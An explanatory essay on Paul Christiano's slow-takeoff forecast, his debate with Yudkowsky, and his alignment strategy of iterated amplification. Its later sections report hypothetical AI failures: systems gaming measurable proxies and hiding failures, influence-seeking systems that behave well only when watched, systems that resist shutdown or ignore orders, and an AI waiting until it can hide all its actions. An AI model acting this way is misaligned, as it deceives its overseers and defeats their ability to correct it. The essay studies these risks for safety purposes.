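# Paul Christiano's slow-takeoff view and the alignment strategy built on it

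## What Christiano means by a slow takeoff and why he expected one

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how long it would last, because its length affects how much warning people would get and how much they could fix along the way. Paul Christiano, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that he expected AI to transform the economy over several years before anyone built superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything.

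The forecast matters for alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its operators want. If increasingly capable systems arrive one after another, with time between them, researchers can find faults in the weaker systems first. They can also practise AI-assisted oversight, in which AI systems help people judge, correct and train other AI systems. Christiano mostly has in mind prosaic AI, his name for advanced AI built by scaling up known machine-learning methods, with no new insight into intelligence.

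Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked at OpenAI, where he later ran the language-model alignment team, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). He left to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now heads the Center again. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He told Patel that he sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

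### The definition and its arithmetic

Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of world output, the total value of goods and services that the world produces in a year. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over some "complete" four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. He used output as a proxy for AI's broader impact because he thought that other large effects, including military advantages, would roughly keep pace with it.

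A fast takeoff is a one-year doubling of world output, or a takeover by AI, with no complete four-year doubling before it. The definition has to include takeover because some proponents of a fast takeoff expect AI to take over before output ever doubles in a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent, commented on Christiano's essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then argued with him about it. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky describes a world in which growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. This is plainly a case of what Christiano was arguing against, even though it includes no one-year doubling.

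The word "complete" means that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Suppose output stays at 100 for three years and leaps to 200 in the fourth. Output has then doubled over the four years as well as over the last one, so if the two intervals could overlap, even the most sudden leap would count as a slow takeoff.

At 3% a year, the growth rate Christiano took as normal, output doubles in about 23 years. An eight-year doubling needs growth of 9% a year, a four-year doubling 19%, a two-year doubling 41% and a one-year doubling 100%. In a "slow" takeoff, the world economy therefore grows about six times as fast as usual for four years, and then faster still. Other writers use the word differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years and fast if it took minutes to days, as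 AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) recounts. Most of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Whether a given path of AI progress counts as slow depends on how quickly AI's own output grows, and a small model makes the dependence exact. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that world output is simply human output plus AI output. Hold human output constant and call it 1. Let AI output, A, multiply by g every year. World output will double over the coming year once

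1 + gA = 2(1 + A), that is, once A = 1/(g − 2).

If g is 2 or less, world output never doubles within a year, because it always grows more slowly than AI output. If g is 3, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. World output is then 2. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and world output was 1.01, so world output has grown by a factor of 1.98. If human output also grew by half a percent a year, that would be a full doubling. If g is 10, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is an eighth of human output, and world output has grown by about 12% over the previous four years.

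| Yearly multiplication of AI output (g) | AI output as a share of human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of world output over the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | ×2.85 |
| 3 | 100% | ×1.98 |
| 5 | 33% | ×1.33 |
| 10 | 12.5% | ×1.12 |

AI output grows along a smooth exponential curve in every row, differing only in speed, yet at g = 5 or g = 10 the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, without any jump in the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, raises this problem and describes the difficulty of drawing a plausible curve on which AI shows up in output well before it becomes superintelligent. A reply, evidently by Christiano because its writer describes the original odds of a fast takeoff as his own, works through the case of threefold growth and places the boundary between slow and fast at about that rate. A slow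 takeoff in the defined sense therefore requires more than gradual technical progress. AI output must also grow less than about threefold a year as it overtakes human output, or something outside the simple model must spread AI's effects over a longer time.

### Why "slow" means that AI matters sooner

Christiano headed one part of the essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress", meaning faster progress before superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a fast takeoff, 2039 is a fairly ordinary year, with economic growth still near 3% and AI's effects so far looking trivial compared with those to come. If takeoff is slow, the economy has already had several years of unprecedented growth by 2039. Christiano thought the two camps mostly agreed about what a superintelligent AI could do but disagreed about what the world would be like when it arrived. He thought the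 world would already be in upheaval and that most people would have noticed.

Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. He pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the large effects they predict may come later in calendar time, even if they come earlier relative to superintelligence. He is right about calendar time, since the essay's heading holds only relative to the date of superintelligence, and the two camps have no reason to agree on that date. For planning, though, the relative claim is what matters, because it concerns how much people will have seen and tried before the most dangerous systems exist.

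### The argument from the slightly worse version

The central argument of "Takeoff speeds" is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly less intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build. This weaker AI would have almost as much impact: it would make possible almost as fast growth and almost as great military capabilities. The same reasoning applies to the system before that one, and so on back. AI's effects on the world would therefore increase across successive systems, without a single jump at the end.

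Christiano also put the point in terms of money. Suppose a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum, train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and collect six months of enormous profits. Similarly, if a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival could have gained a fairly large advantage earlier and for less money. Investors and governments who see such opportunities will take them, and the systems they build will fill the gap in capabilities that a fast takeoff requires.

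Hardly anyone disputes that weaker versions will come first. Yudkowsky agreed, though he remarked that one can always find some precursor by looking hard enough. The main disagreement is about how much impact the weaker versions will have. Yudkowsky denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. His favourite evidence is that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI systems for it.

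The arithmetic above also shows that the argument gives the order of events but not the time between them. Someone could accept the argument and still think that the slightly worse AI will precede the incredible one by three weeks. To conclude that years will separate the two, Christiano needs a rate of progress.

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said he expected AI systems in any given domain to become gradually more useful until their output was comparable to that of the people working in it. After that, the pace would depend on how long AI took to double its impact, which he put at something like one year rather than weeks. He expected AI to be improving about as fast when it matched those workers as it had been just before, unless research spending had risen sharply in the meantime. His example was programming, where "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants"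 would speed up programmers' work a great deal well before any AI could take over. He based the one-year figure on his judgement of the trends he saw and offered no derivation.

The same picture explains why he did not expect takeoff to last decades. Once AI contributes heavily to AI research, that research speeds up. Christiano imagined that after AI had doubled the pace of the whole field, the pace might double again in another six months, and then again in three. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid growth in capability that may result. Christiano expected something like this, but he disputed that it would begin abruptly, since an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that is great at it.

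In the essay, Christiano described the length of the transition in terms of economic growth. AI that is "merely very powerful" might bring growth of 50% a year, and more powerful AI would later bring 100%. Readers discussing *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay that doubts AI's effect on growth, quoted his estimate that the gap between the two would be "years rather than months or decades". As an illustration, if each doubling of output takes half as long as the last, the economy grows eightfold in the seven years from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling. Christiano thought this pace would give policy-makers some time to understand what was going on and researchers some time to experiment, but that people could easily waste those few years unless they had prepared beforehand.

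### Three reasons to expect a jump, and his answers

In much of the essay, Christiano replied to arguments that AI will be an exception among technologies. One of them is that general intelligence depends on a missing insight, which he called the "secret sauce". According to this argument, AI systems will remain narrow tools until one group finds the insight and its system leaps ahead of all the others.

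Christiano answered that technologies had seldom developed like this, and that he saw no reason for advanced AI to be more of an exception than other technologies. He thought the closest comparison was past applications of AI, which had depended relatively little on single key insights. He asked the other side for its best historical examples. A day before his essay, the research group AI Impacts had published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which examined much the same question. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. The group found that large jumps were very rare across technologies in general, and it knew of no compelling argument that AI should be more prone to them. However, it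 called the question open and noted that many who had thought about it disagreed.

In response to the request for examples, Yudkowsky listed fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. Christiano's reply about Go shows why he was confident. He said that a field in which few people have spent much money is easy to transform, because a large company can outspend everyone before it. He did not expect this to be possible with the most advanced AI. He guessed that the industry would by then have put trillions of dollars into research, and a newcomer with a clever idea would be competing with all of it. This is a sensible reason to expect fewer surprises as a field grows, but it applies only if the money is spent before someone has the insight that could cause a jump.

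The next argument concerns a threshold of generality, which Christiano calls "universality." An AI below the threshold can do only what its designers trained it for, while one above it can keep learning until it can do practically anything. People who make this argument tend to picture a weak AI as a human with a handicap that shrinks each year. In this picture, the AI crosses the threshold when the handicap disappears, and everything changes at once.

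Christiano thought this picture was wrong because designers will try to make early systems as useful as they can. If generality is so valuable, they will accept higher cost, lower speed or less skill at particular tasks to get it early. The first general systems will then be slow, expensive or not very smart, and will improve gradually. The argument for a jump survives only if no such sacrifice can produce generality without some special ingredient, and Christiano himself said that this is almost the missing-insight argument again. He added that he believed researchers in 2018 could already build a universal learner if they tried, but that it would be far too slow to be worth the trouble. He did not argue for this in the essay and said that his case did not depend on it. Yudkowsky found it quite plausible that early general systems would be poor, but he objected to the step from there to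 several years of economic growth.

The last of the three concerns deployment. Companies take years to adopt a new tool because they must adapt it to their work, retrain their staff and rebuild the systems around it. A very capable AI could do most of that work itself. Weak AI might therefore stay underused while laboratories build stronger systems, until one arrives that needs no help and the accumulated progress affects the world all at once. Christiano replied, as before, that if current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be quick, the AI developed in between will take an intermediate time. This reply works well for delays that more capable software can shorten, but less well for those caused by law and bureaucracy, which Yudkowsky thought were most of the problem.

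Christiano knew that a reader might find each argument for a jump weak and still be impressed by how many there were. He replied that every one of them was compatible with continuous, steadily accelerating growth, so their number was not evidence against it. That reply is a little hasty, because several independent arguments, each with a modest chance of being right, together give some reason to expect a jump, and his own odds allow for one.

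### What the historical record contains

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one, partly because he believed anything more abrupt would have no precedent in economic history. AI Impacts tested this belief in 2020. The group searched historical estimates of world output, most of them from a data set by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, for every case in which output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number.

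It found two apparent cases. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in a thousand years, and it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, output doubled in six thousand years, and it had most likely never before doubled in as few as 24,000. At the growth rate just before that period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The older case coincides with the beginning of agriculture. A third candidate, the doubling in the three centuries after 1300, narrowly fails the test because output had already doubled once within the 1,200 years up to 1200.

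The industrial revolution is not on the list because it was a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard. The only precedents for a fast one come from a time for which the figures are largely guesses about population. AI Impacts described the records around 10,000 BC as sparse, and in May 2020 it marked its own spreadsheet as temporarily wrong. When a critic put the finding to Christiano, he conceded that his claim about precedent had been mistaken, though he was sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would make the accelerations less sharp. The concession weakens his case only slightly. Two doubtful cases from before or around the invention of writing hardly make a fast takeoff likely, but they do mean he can no longer argue that nothing of the sort has ever happened.

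### How sure he was

Christiano was never very confident in the forecast. He put the probability of a fast takeoff, as he defined it, at about 30%. Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten), likewise gives a figure of about one in three and describes Christiano as a gradualist only in a relative sense.

The reply under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the figure to between 40% and 50%. Its writer judged that the output of general AI systems was already more than tripling each year, which means a fast takeoff in the simple model above. He expected reality to be slower than the model for several reasons. People and AI systems produce more together than they would separately, so AI adds to output while it is still too weak to replace anyone. New computers and large training runs take time and money however many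 AI researchers there are. Investment also cannot keep rising at the same rate once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. On the other hand, AI labour may go disproportionately into AI research and speed up progress long before it makes up much of the economy.

Most of the added probability was for takeoffs close to the boundary between slow and fast. The writer's estimate for something like Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the world goes almost directly from normal life to superintelligence, had kept falling and was below 10%. In the simple model, a fast takeoff can differ little from a slow one. If AI output multiplies by 3.5 a year, world output grows by about 66% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. This counts as a fast takeoff because output doesn't double in those four years, but they would still be by far the fastest four years of growth in the history of the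 world economy.

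## The case for a fast takeoff and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff as early as 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades or longer, with each invention leading to the next, as steam engines led to railways. Yudkowsky wrote his September 2021 commentary on "Takeoff speeds" at the request of the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

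Yudkowsky argued that small improvements in technology could produce large jumps in what an AI can work out, and that small gains in that ability could produce large jumps in the AI's effect on the world. He didn't deny that technology itself improves in small steps. His main objections all concern cases where a small change might have a very large result.

### Humans and chimpanzees

General intelligence has appeared only once, in humans, and its effects came suddenly, which is why Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is between humans and chimpanzees. The genetic difference between the two can't be very large, because natural selection adds genes slowly and had only a few million years to do it. It shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and people with much the same brains later designed nuclear power plants.

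Christiano replies that evolution selected only weakly for passing on knowledge, because doing so is very valuable to a group but brings little benefit to the individual, and selection acts mostly on individuals. Selection also can't favour a skill because it will be useful many generations later. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science or culture could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. Once selection began to favour them, ability would have risen quickly. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should find the easy improvements early and usefulness should climb steadily.

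Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because it gives a reason why the human jump might not happen again but no account of the curve AI will follow instead. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small addition to an ape's brain produced a mind that can master subjects its ancestors never met. Such designs therefore exist, and AI researchers could come across one. He granted that systems trained with current methods learn differently, by picking up vast numbers of shallow patterns, and that they might master some fields before any system has human generality. But he saw no reason to assume that this stage would last long enough for the world economy to double.

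When the two returned to the biology a week later, Christiano said he thought humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size, or in changes of the kind already under way among primates. He noted that brain growth had been accelerating in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. Yudkowsky answered that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. He argued that if size were enough, some large animal should have become intelligent first, so human ancestors must have had better algorithms, which made extra neurons worth having. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher in the discussion, noted that this was evidence for an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not specifically between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky accepted that his model didn't require the later innovation in the same way, though he still expected that brain algorithms had changed a good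 deal since the split from chimpanzees. This weakens his best example. If the decisive improvements came before that split, intelligence may have grown fairly smoothly afterward, with only its impact arriving suddenly.

Ngo assessed Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. If the reply needs both claims to be true and they are independent, it has about a 15% chance of being right. That is probably too harsh, because Christiano doesn't need developers to find every such improvement. People can also supply skills that an AI lacks, as Ngo acknowledged, so an AI can be useful long before it has every skill a task requires.

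One of Ngo's explanations for the late arrival of culture supports Yudkowsky's view. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the chain of animals that have the skill, including the one that starts it, is on average 1/(1 − p) long. That is 10 animals at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile, even if evolution had been selecting for it throughout.

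Ngo also doubted that developers would always train AI directly for the skills they want. They might train it on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, much as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-3. They could then miss simple improvements for the same reasons that evolution did. Ngo concluded that Christiano's reply was plausible but "far from fully convincing". That seems fair, since Christiano gave a reason not to assume that AI must repeat the human jump but didn't show that it won't.

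### A chain reaction in AI research

Christiano had written that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear pile, an early reactor in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits each split causes. The reaction dies out if this factor is 0.999 and grows exponentially if it is 1.001.

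The same arithmetic applies to an AI that does AI research. Suppose each improvement lets the AI find k more of the same size, and people supply the first one.

| Multiplication factor (k) | Gain per round after 10,000 rounds | Total gain over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | practically 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | practically 0 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.00005 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 22,000 | 22 million |

As long as k is below 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − k), the same formula as for the chain of learners. Raising k by just 0.2%, from 0.999 to 1.001, multiplies the total gain by about 22,000. A developer could improve a system in small, regular steps and see only modest returns until one more step set off runaway growth. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might precede the great one by a month, or even an hour.

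However, the table counts rounds and doesn't show how long each one takes. At k = 1.001, the gain per round doubles about every 693 rounds, which is about 12 minutes if a round lasts a second and 58 years if it lasts a month. Each round of a nuclear chain reaction takes a tiny fraction of a second, whereas AI researchers have to run experiments and train new systems. The analogy yields a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are very short or k quickly rises well above 1. Yudkowsky expected this because, once a general AI worked, its developers could give it 100 times as much hardware, and it might run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a human.

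Christiano's main reply was that human researchers are already improving AI, so AI will become the main source of progress when it can improve itself about as fast as they can improve it. If people double AI's capability in a year, AI working alone should overtake them when it too needs about a year. Christiano asked why it would instead overtake them only when it could double its capability in ten seconds. He compared the transition to cultural evolution overtaking biological evolution, which should have happened when the two were equally fast.

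After the crossover, progress speeds up. If the pace of research doubles over 12 months, then over 6, then over 3, it is twice the original pace after 12 months, four times after 18 and eight times after 21. The intervals add up to 24 months, so all later doublings fall within the last three months. This illustrates the takeoff Christiano had in mind, which starts gradually enough for people to notice but still ends explosively. No real process could follow the series to its end, because computers and experiments take time.

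Yudkowsky doubted that "as fast as the humans" meant anything definite. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and how anyone would measure real progress in AI. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve. This can be measured, but Yudkowsky didn't see why it should be relevant to anything important.

Cotra put the disagreement more clearly by asking how long each AI system would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. A weak enough system would never get there. Christiano expected the first systems that could to need a very long time, and expected that time to fall with later systems, perhaps by half each year. At that rate, a system that needs two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would set off the intelligence explosion long before the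 faster one existed. Yudkowsky expected even the first system that could do it to need only a short time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed even about whether GPT-3 could improve itself. Christiano thought that with a little engineering work it could do so extremely slowly, except that its computers would break before it learned to repair them. Yudkowsky thought it would make no progress even with a billion times as long to think as later systems would have. Nobody can run that experiment, but the answer determines whether the crossover argument applies. The argument requires AI's contribution to research to rise gradually from a low level, which people who believe in a threshold deny.

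Christiano also named conditions under which he would expect a sudden takeoff. If people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research, and then one day became willing, he thought an abrupt acceleration would be very likely. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

### A prototype outside the main industry

The crossover argument concerns an industry that improves its existing systems, but Yudkowsky also thought the decisive AI might be an odd prototype built outside that industry, as the first atomic pile was built outside ordinary military research. He objected that Christiano's forecast rules out what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, important facts that hardly anyone knows. The forecast holds only if nobody can spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before someone else has spent $100 million on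 it. Yudkowsky thought this described a world of unusually well-informed investors, and he pointed out that the real world did not have vaccine factories ready when Covid-19 arrived.

Christiano answered that small ideas rarely have large effects without much more work. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered economically, which is also why few people were competing to build one. The more people have searched a field, the less likely they are to have overlooked something powerful that takes little effort. He regarded nuclear weapons as the most extreme case still plausible for AI.

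The two also tried to estimate how far the Go programs had jumped. Christiano estimated that earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years, up from an initial five or six. He still attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. But a ten-year jump is large, and his explanation is reassuring only if no decisive part of AI research is similarly neglected.

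Other participants argued about how far the history of technology can settle the question. Rob Bensinger, who sided with Yudkowsky, imagined someone in 1800 learning that new physics would make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. He argued that this person should estimate the bomb's full power by studying the physics and ignore the history of boats and buildings. Rohin Shah, who was closer to Christiano, would have started with about a 5% chance of an extraordinary outcome, then raised it after learning that the physics was entirely new. He knew of nothing comparably new about AI. Nate Soares suggested that Christiano's side thought researchers already had nearly all the basic insights and now needed to scale them up, while Yudkowsky's side thought large insights were still missing. If so, the two sides could agree about how industries behave but expect different takeoffs because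 they disagree about whether the existing industry is working on the right technology.

### Whether world output would show it

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay on trend until the end, even if weaker AI was impressive. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if permission to sell the vaccine takes years. Better house designs don't help where building the houses is illegal. He thought cleverness was rewarded in the economy only when there was enough of it to get around the rules, as there was with Bitcoin. In one of his examples, the company whose AI ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would have approved the car a few years too late.

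Christiano and Cotra replied that housing and medicine were the wrong industries to look at. Early growth would come from factories, robots, solar panels, mining equipment, computer chips and data centres, where regulation is lighter and many customers are other businesses. Christiano thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build such things. Yudkowsky conceded that growth of this kind could be part of an intelligence explosion, even if it added little to total output. If making computing hardware accounted for 2.5% of world output and then quadrupled, total output would rise by only about 7.5%.

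Christiano's probable reply under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* grants that a takeoff could count as fast or slow depending on how output is measured, and in particular on how one values AI research relative to other work. The takeoff would very likely count as slow if revenue from general AI reached tens of trillions of dollars beforehand, but if it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

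Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made a more basic criticism. He argued that people should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI lead to both economic growth and the point of no return, but the two may depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays. To transform the economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace very large numbers of workers, and companies have to build factories and redesign products. But a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Even less might be enough if an AI could persuade governments to ignore the few people warning about it.

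Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled much of the Americas, but world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on the comparison, and Christiano objected to it. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy each generation in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared.

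That answer is reasonable for software but weaker for new factories and governments. It also doesn't refute Kokotajlo's main point, that the order of the two events is uncertain. In one of his scenarios, a very expensive AI overcomes its opponents early, but its cost and other bottlenecks hold back growth, so output doubles over four years before it doubles over one. That counts as a slow takeoff, even though the point of no return came before the growth. In another scenario, AI improves gradually and the public becomes very alarmed, but slow adoption keeps growth at about 3% a year. Then growth jumps to 300%, so the takeoff counts as fast. Kokotajlo proposed judging speed by other signs, such as whether smaller failures come first, whether people are aware of the risk, and whether several projects are close to the lead.

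### Smooth progress without early growth

Christiano forecasts that AI capability will grow without large jumps and that weaker AI will transform the economy before superintelligence arrives. The arguments about chimpanzees, chain reactions and secrets mostly concern capability, while those about regulation and the point of no return concern the economy. In the 2021 discussion, Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky allowed for a couple of years between subhuman and superhuman AI, which was roughly what Christiano expected. She suspected that much of their disagreement was about the impact of earlier systems.

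AI capability can grow smoothly but still faster than the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps but which nobody would want to ski down. The essay discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

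The delay in adoption matters as much as the shape of the capability curve. Suppose that businesses take four years to put a new ability to use. When superhuman AI arrives, they will have only just finished deploying the AI of four years earlier, which could do 20% of jobs. If the people it replaced have all moved to the remaining jobs, output is about a quarter higher. Adding ordinary growth of 3% a year brings the rise to about 40% in four years, far short of doubling. Superintelligence has arrived before the economic transformation, even though capability never jumped. If businesses needed only one year, they would already be using AI that could do every job, and the economy would have been transformed.

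A threshold in AI's ability to hide its actions could have a similar effect. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before it acts. A small gain in ability would then produce a large change in behaviour, which is also part of the dispute over whether people can learn from early failures.

The economy could also change before AI capability jumps. Yudkowsky imagined a fairly crude AI that persuades voters in several rich countries to accept open borders and more housing, which doubles world output over four years. Then a far more general AI is built and kills everyone. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though people gained no experience with anything like the later system during the years of growth.

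## The alignment strategy built on a gradual takeoff

Christiano settled on his approach to alignment before he published his forecast. In a November 2016 essay on prosaic AI alignment, he argued that systems built with known machine-learning methods should probably be the field's largest focus. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that advanced AI would be built this way, and a much higher chance if it arrived soon. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then.

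Christiano worried about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results that a computer can measure. He imagined a company run entirely by software that had learned to maximise profit. While the software was weak, its owners and the law could restrain it. A much more powerful version might extort money or manipulate governments, and nobody knew how to train it to carry out its owners' wishes instead. Companies could agree to use only restricted systems, but any company that broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

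Christiano argued against waiting until such systems exist to work on aligning them, because knowing the missing details would save surprisingly little work. Suppose the right method depends entirely on one unknown feature of future AI, and the most likely possibility has probability p. Researchers who assume that possibility today will be right with probability p, so waiting for the answer makes their work at most 1/p times as productive. If p is 25%, waiting makes it at most four times as productive.

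He also doubted that building prosaic AI would by itself teach anyone how to align it. This is in slight tension with his later hope of learning from successive systems, but the two views are compatible if researchers already have methods to try when each system arrives. In 2022 he still thought researchers would be much better off starting with a plan that looked workable on paper.

### How alignment could fail during a slow takeoff

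Christiano did not think a slow takeoff would be safe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two ways people could lose control of the future as AI spreads through the economy, and wrote that he was "scared even if we have several years".

One scenario begins with the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and trial and error works much better on the easier goal. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through huge numbers of strategies. An automated police force might suppress complaints and hide its own failures. Investment advisers might merely persuade investors that their money is changing the world. For a while people could respond by choosing better measures, but eventually that job would become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to more AI systems that also pursue something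 measurable. Since people really would be getting richer for a time, they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

The other failure comes from AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep whichever versions of a system score well in training, and a version that seeks influence will score well too if it understands that good behaviour is the way to get it. Christiano found it very plausible that such systems would appear by default. He was somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire the intended goal before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence this way. But once influence-seeking systems exist, rewarding apparent good behaviour only encourages them to keep up the appearance. They would make themselves useful until society depended on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover from a widespread failure. A war or cyberattack might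 then set off a cascade in which one automated system after another stopped cooperating.

Warnings might come first, such as an automated company running off with its funds. But Christiano pointed out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without seeing one they may not agree to an expensive response. He expected much the same problems in a faster takeoff, but inside a single AI laboratory.

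AI risk researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers wrongly assume these failures involve no violent takeover. The essay encourages this mistake because Christiano opens by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that suddenly overpowers its creators. But he later describes generals whose automated forces ignore their orders, and police systems that seize resources and resist being switched off. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that there was a good chance of an abrupt AI "coup", and complained that people kept replacing this risk with duller stories.

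### Iterated amplification

If AI systems become too capable for people to judge unaided, people will need help. Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for making that help improve as the systems do. A person splits a question that is too hard for the current model into parts, gives the parts to several copies of the model, and combines their answers. Developers then train the next model to give the combined answer directly. The person uses copies of this new model to answer a harder question, and the cycle repeats.

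For instance, a model that can check one page of computer code for security flaws could help a person check a longer section. The next model learns to check a section of that length by itself, and several copies of it can help a person check a whole program. At each stage, the overseer is a person working with several copies of the current model, and this group should be more capable than any one copy. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about training in which the reward "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". A sudden jump in capability would break the method, because the new model could be too far ahead of its overseers. The method would still work if capability grew in smaller steps, even if those steps came quickly.

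Yudkowsky objected in 2018 that small errors would survive each round. He argued that a model trained to imitate a person is never a perfect copy, and that combining many slightly faulty copies might not produce a sound system. Christiano replied that he wasn't counting on perfect copies, because the overseers at each round should be able to find and correct faults in the model they are training. He added that a model that is trying to help will also help them correct it.

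Suppose each answer draws on five copies, one uncorrected error spoils the whole answer, and each round of training adds new errors at a rate of 1%. The overseers then have to correct more than 80% of the errors they inherit to keep the error rate from climbing. If they correct a share c, each round multiplies the inherited errors by about 5(1 − c). At c = 90%, the multiplier is 0.5 and the error rate settles at about 2%. At c = 70%, the multiplier is 1.5 and the error rate reaches roughly 20% by the sixth model.

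That may be achievable for honest mistakes. An influence-seeking model is a harder case, because it behaves well whenever it expects someone to check. Christiano had already written in 2019 that attempts to suppress influence-seeking behaviour work only while the overseer knows something the system doesn't.

### What the 2022 argument requires

Christiano wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. It contains 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement, most of them stated without argument. Several of the disagreements together make a case for working out alignment on successive systems.

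The strategy assumes that weaker AI systems will resemble later ones. Yudkowsky feared that a method that works on an unintelligent system would fail on a very intelligent one. Christiano answered that nobody needs to make that leap, because developers keep training their systems as intelligence gradually rises. If he is right, researchers can learn something about stronger systems by studying failures in weaker ones.

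He also expected AI to help with alignment research. Systems that propose ideas, spot problems in them and suggest changes should be of some use well before AI can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. His view of a gradual crossover in AI research matters for safety because it means that recursive self-improvement would speed up alignment research as well as bring the danger closer. He at first wrote that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete while it still understood much of the world less well than people do. He withdrew this claim when a reader questioned it, though he still thought AI's contribution might be large compared with people's.

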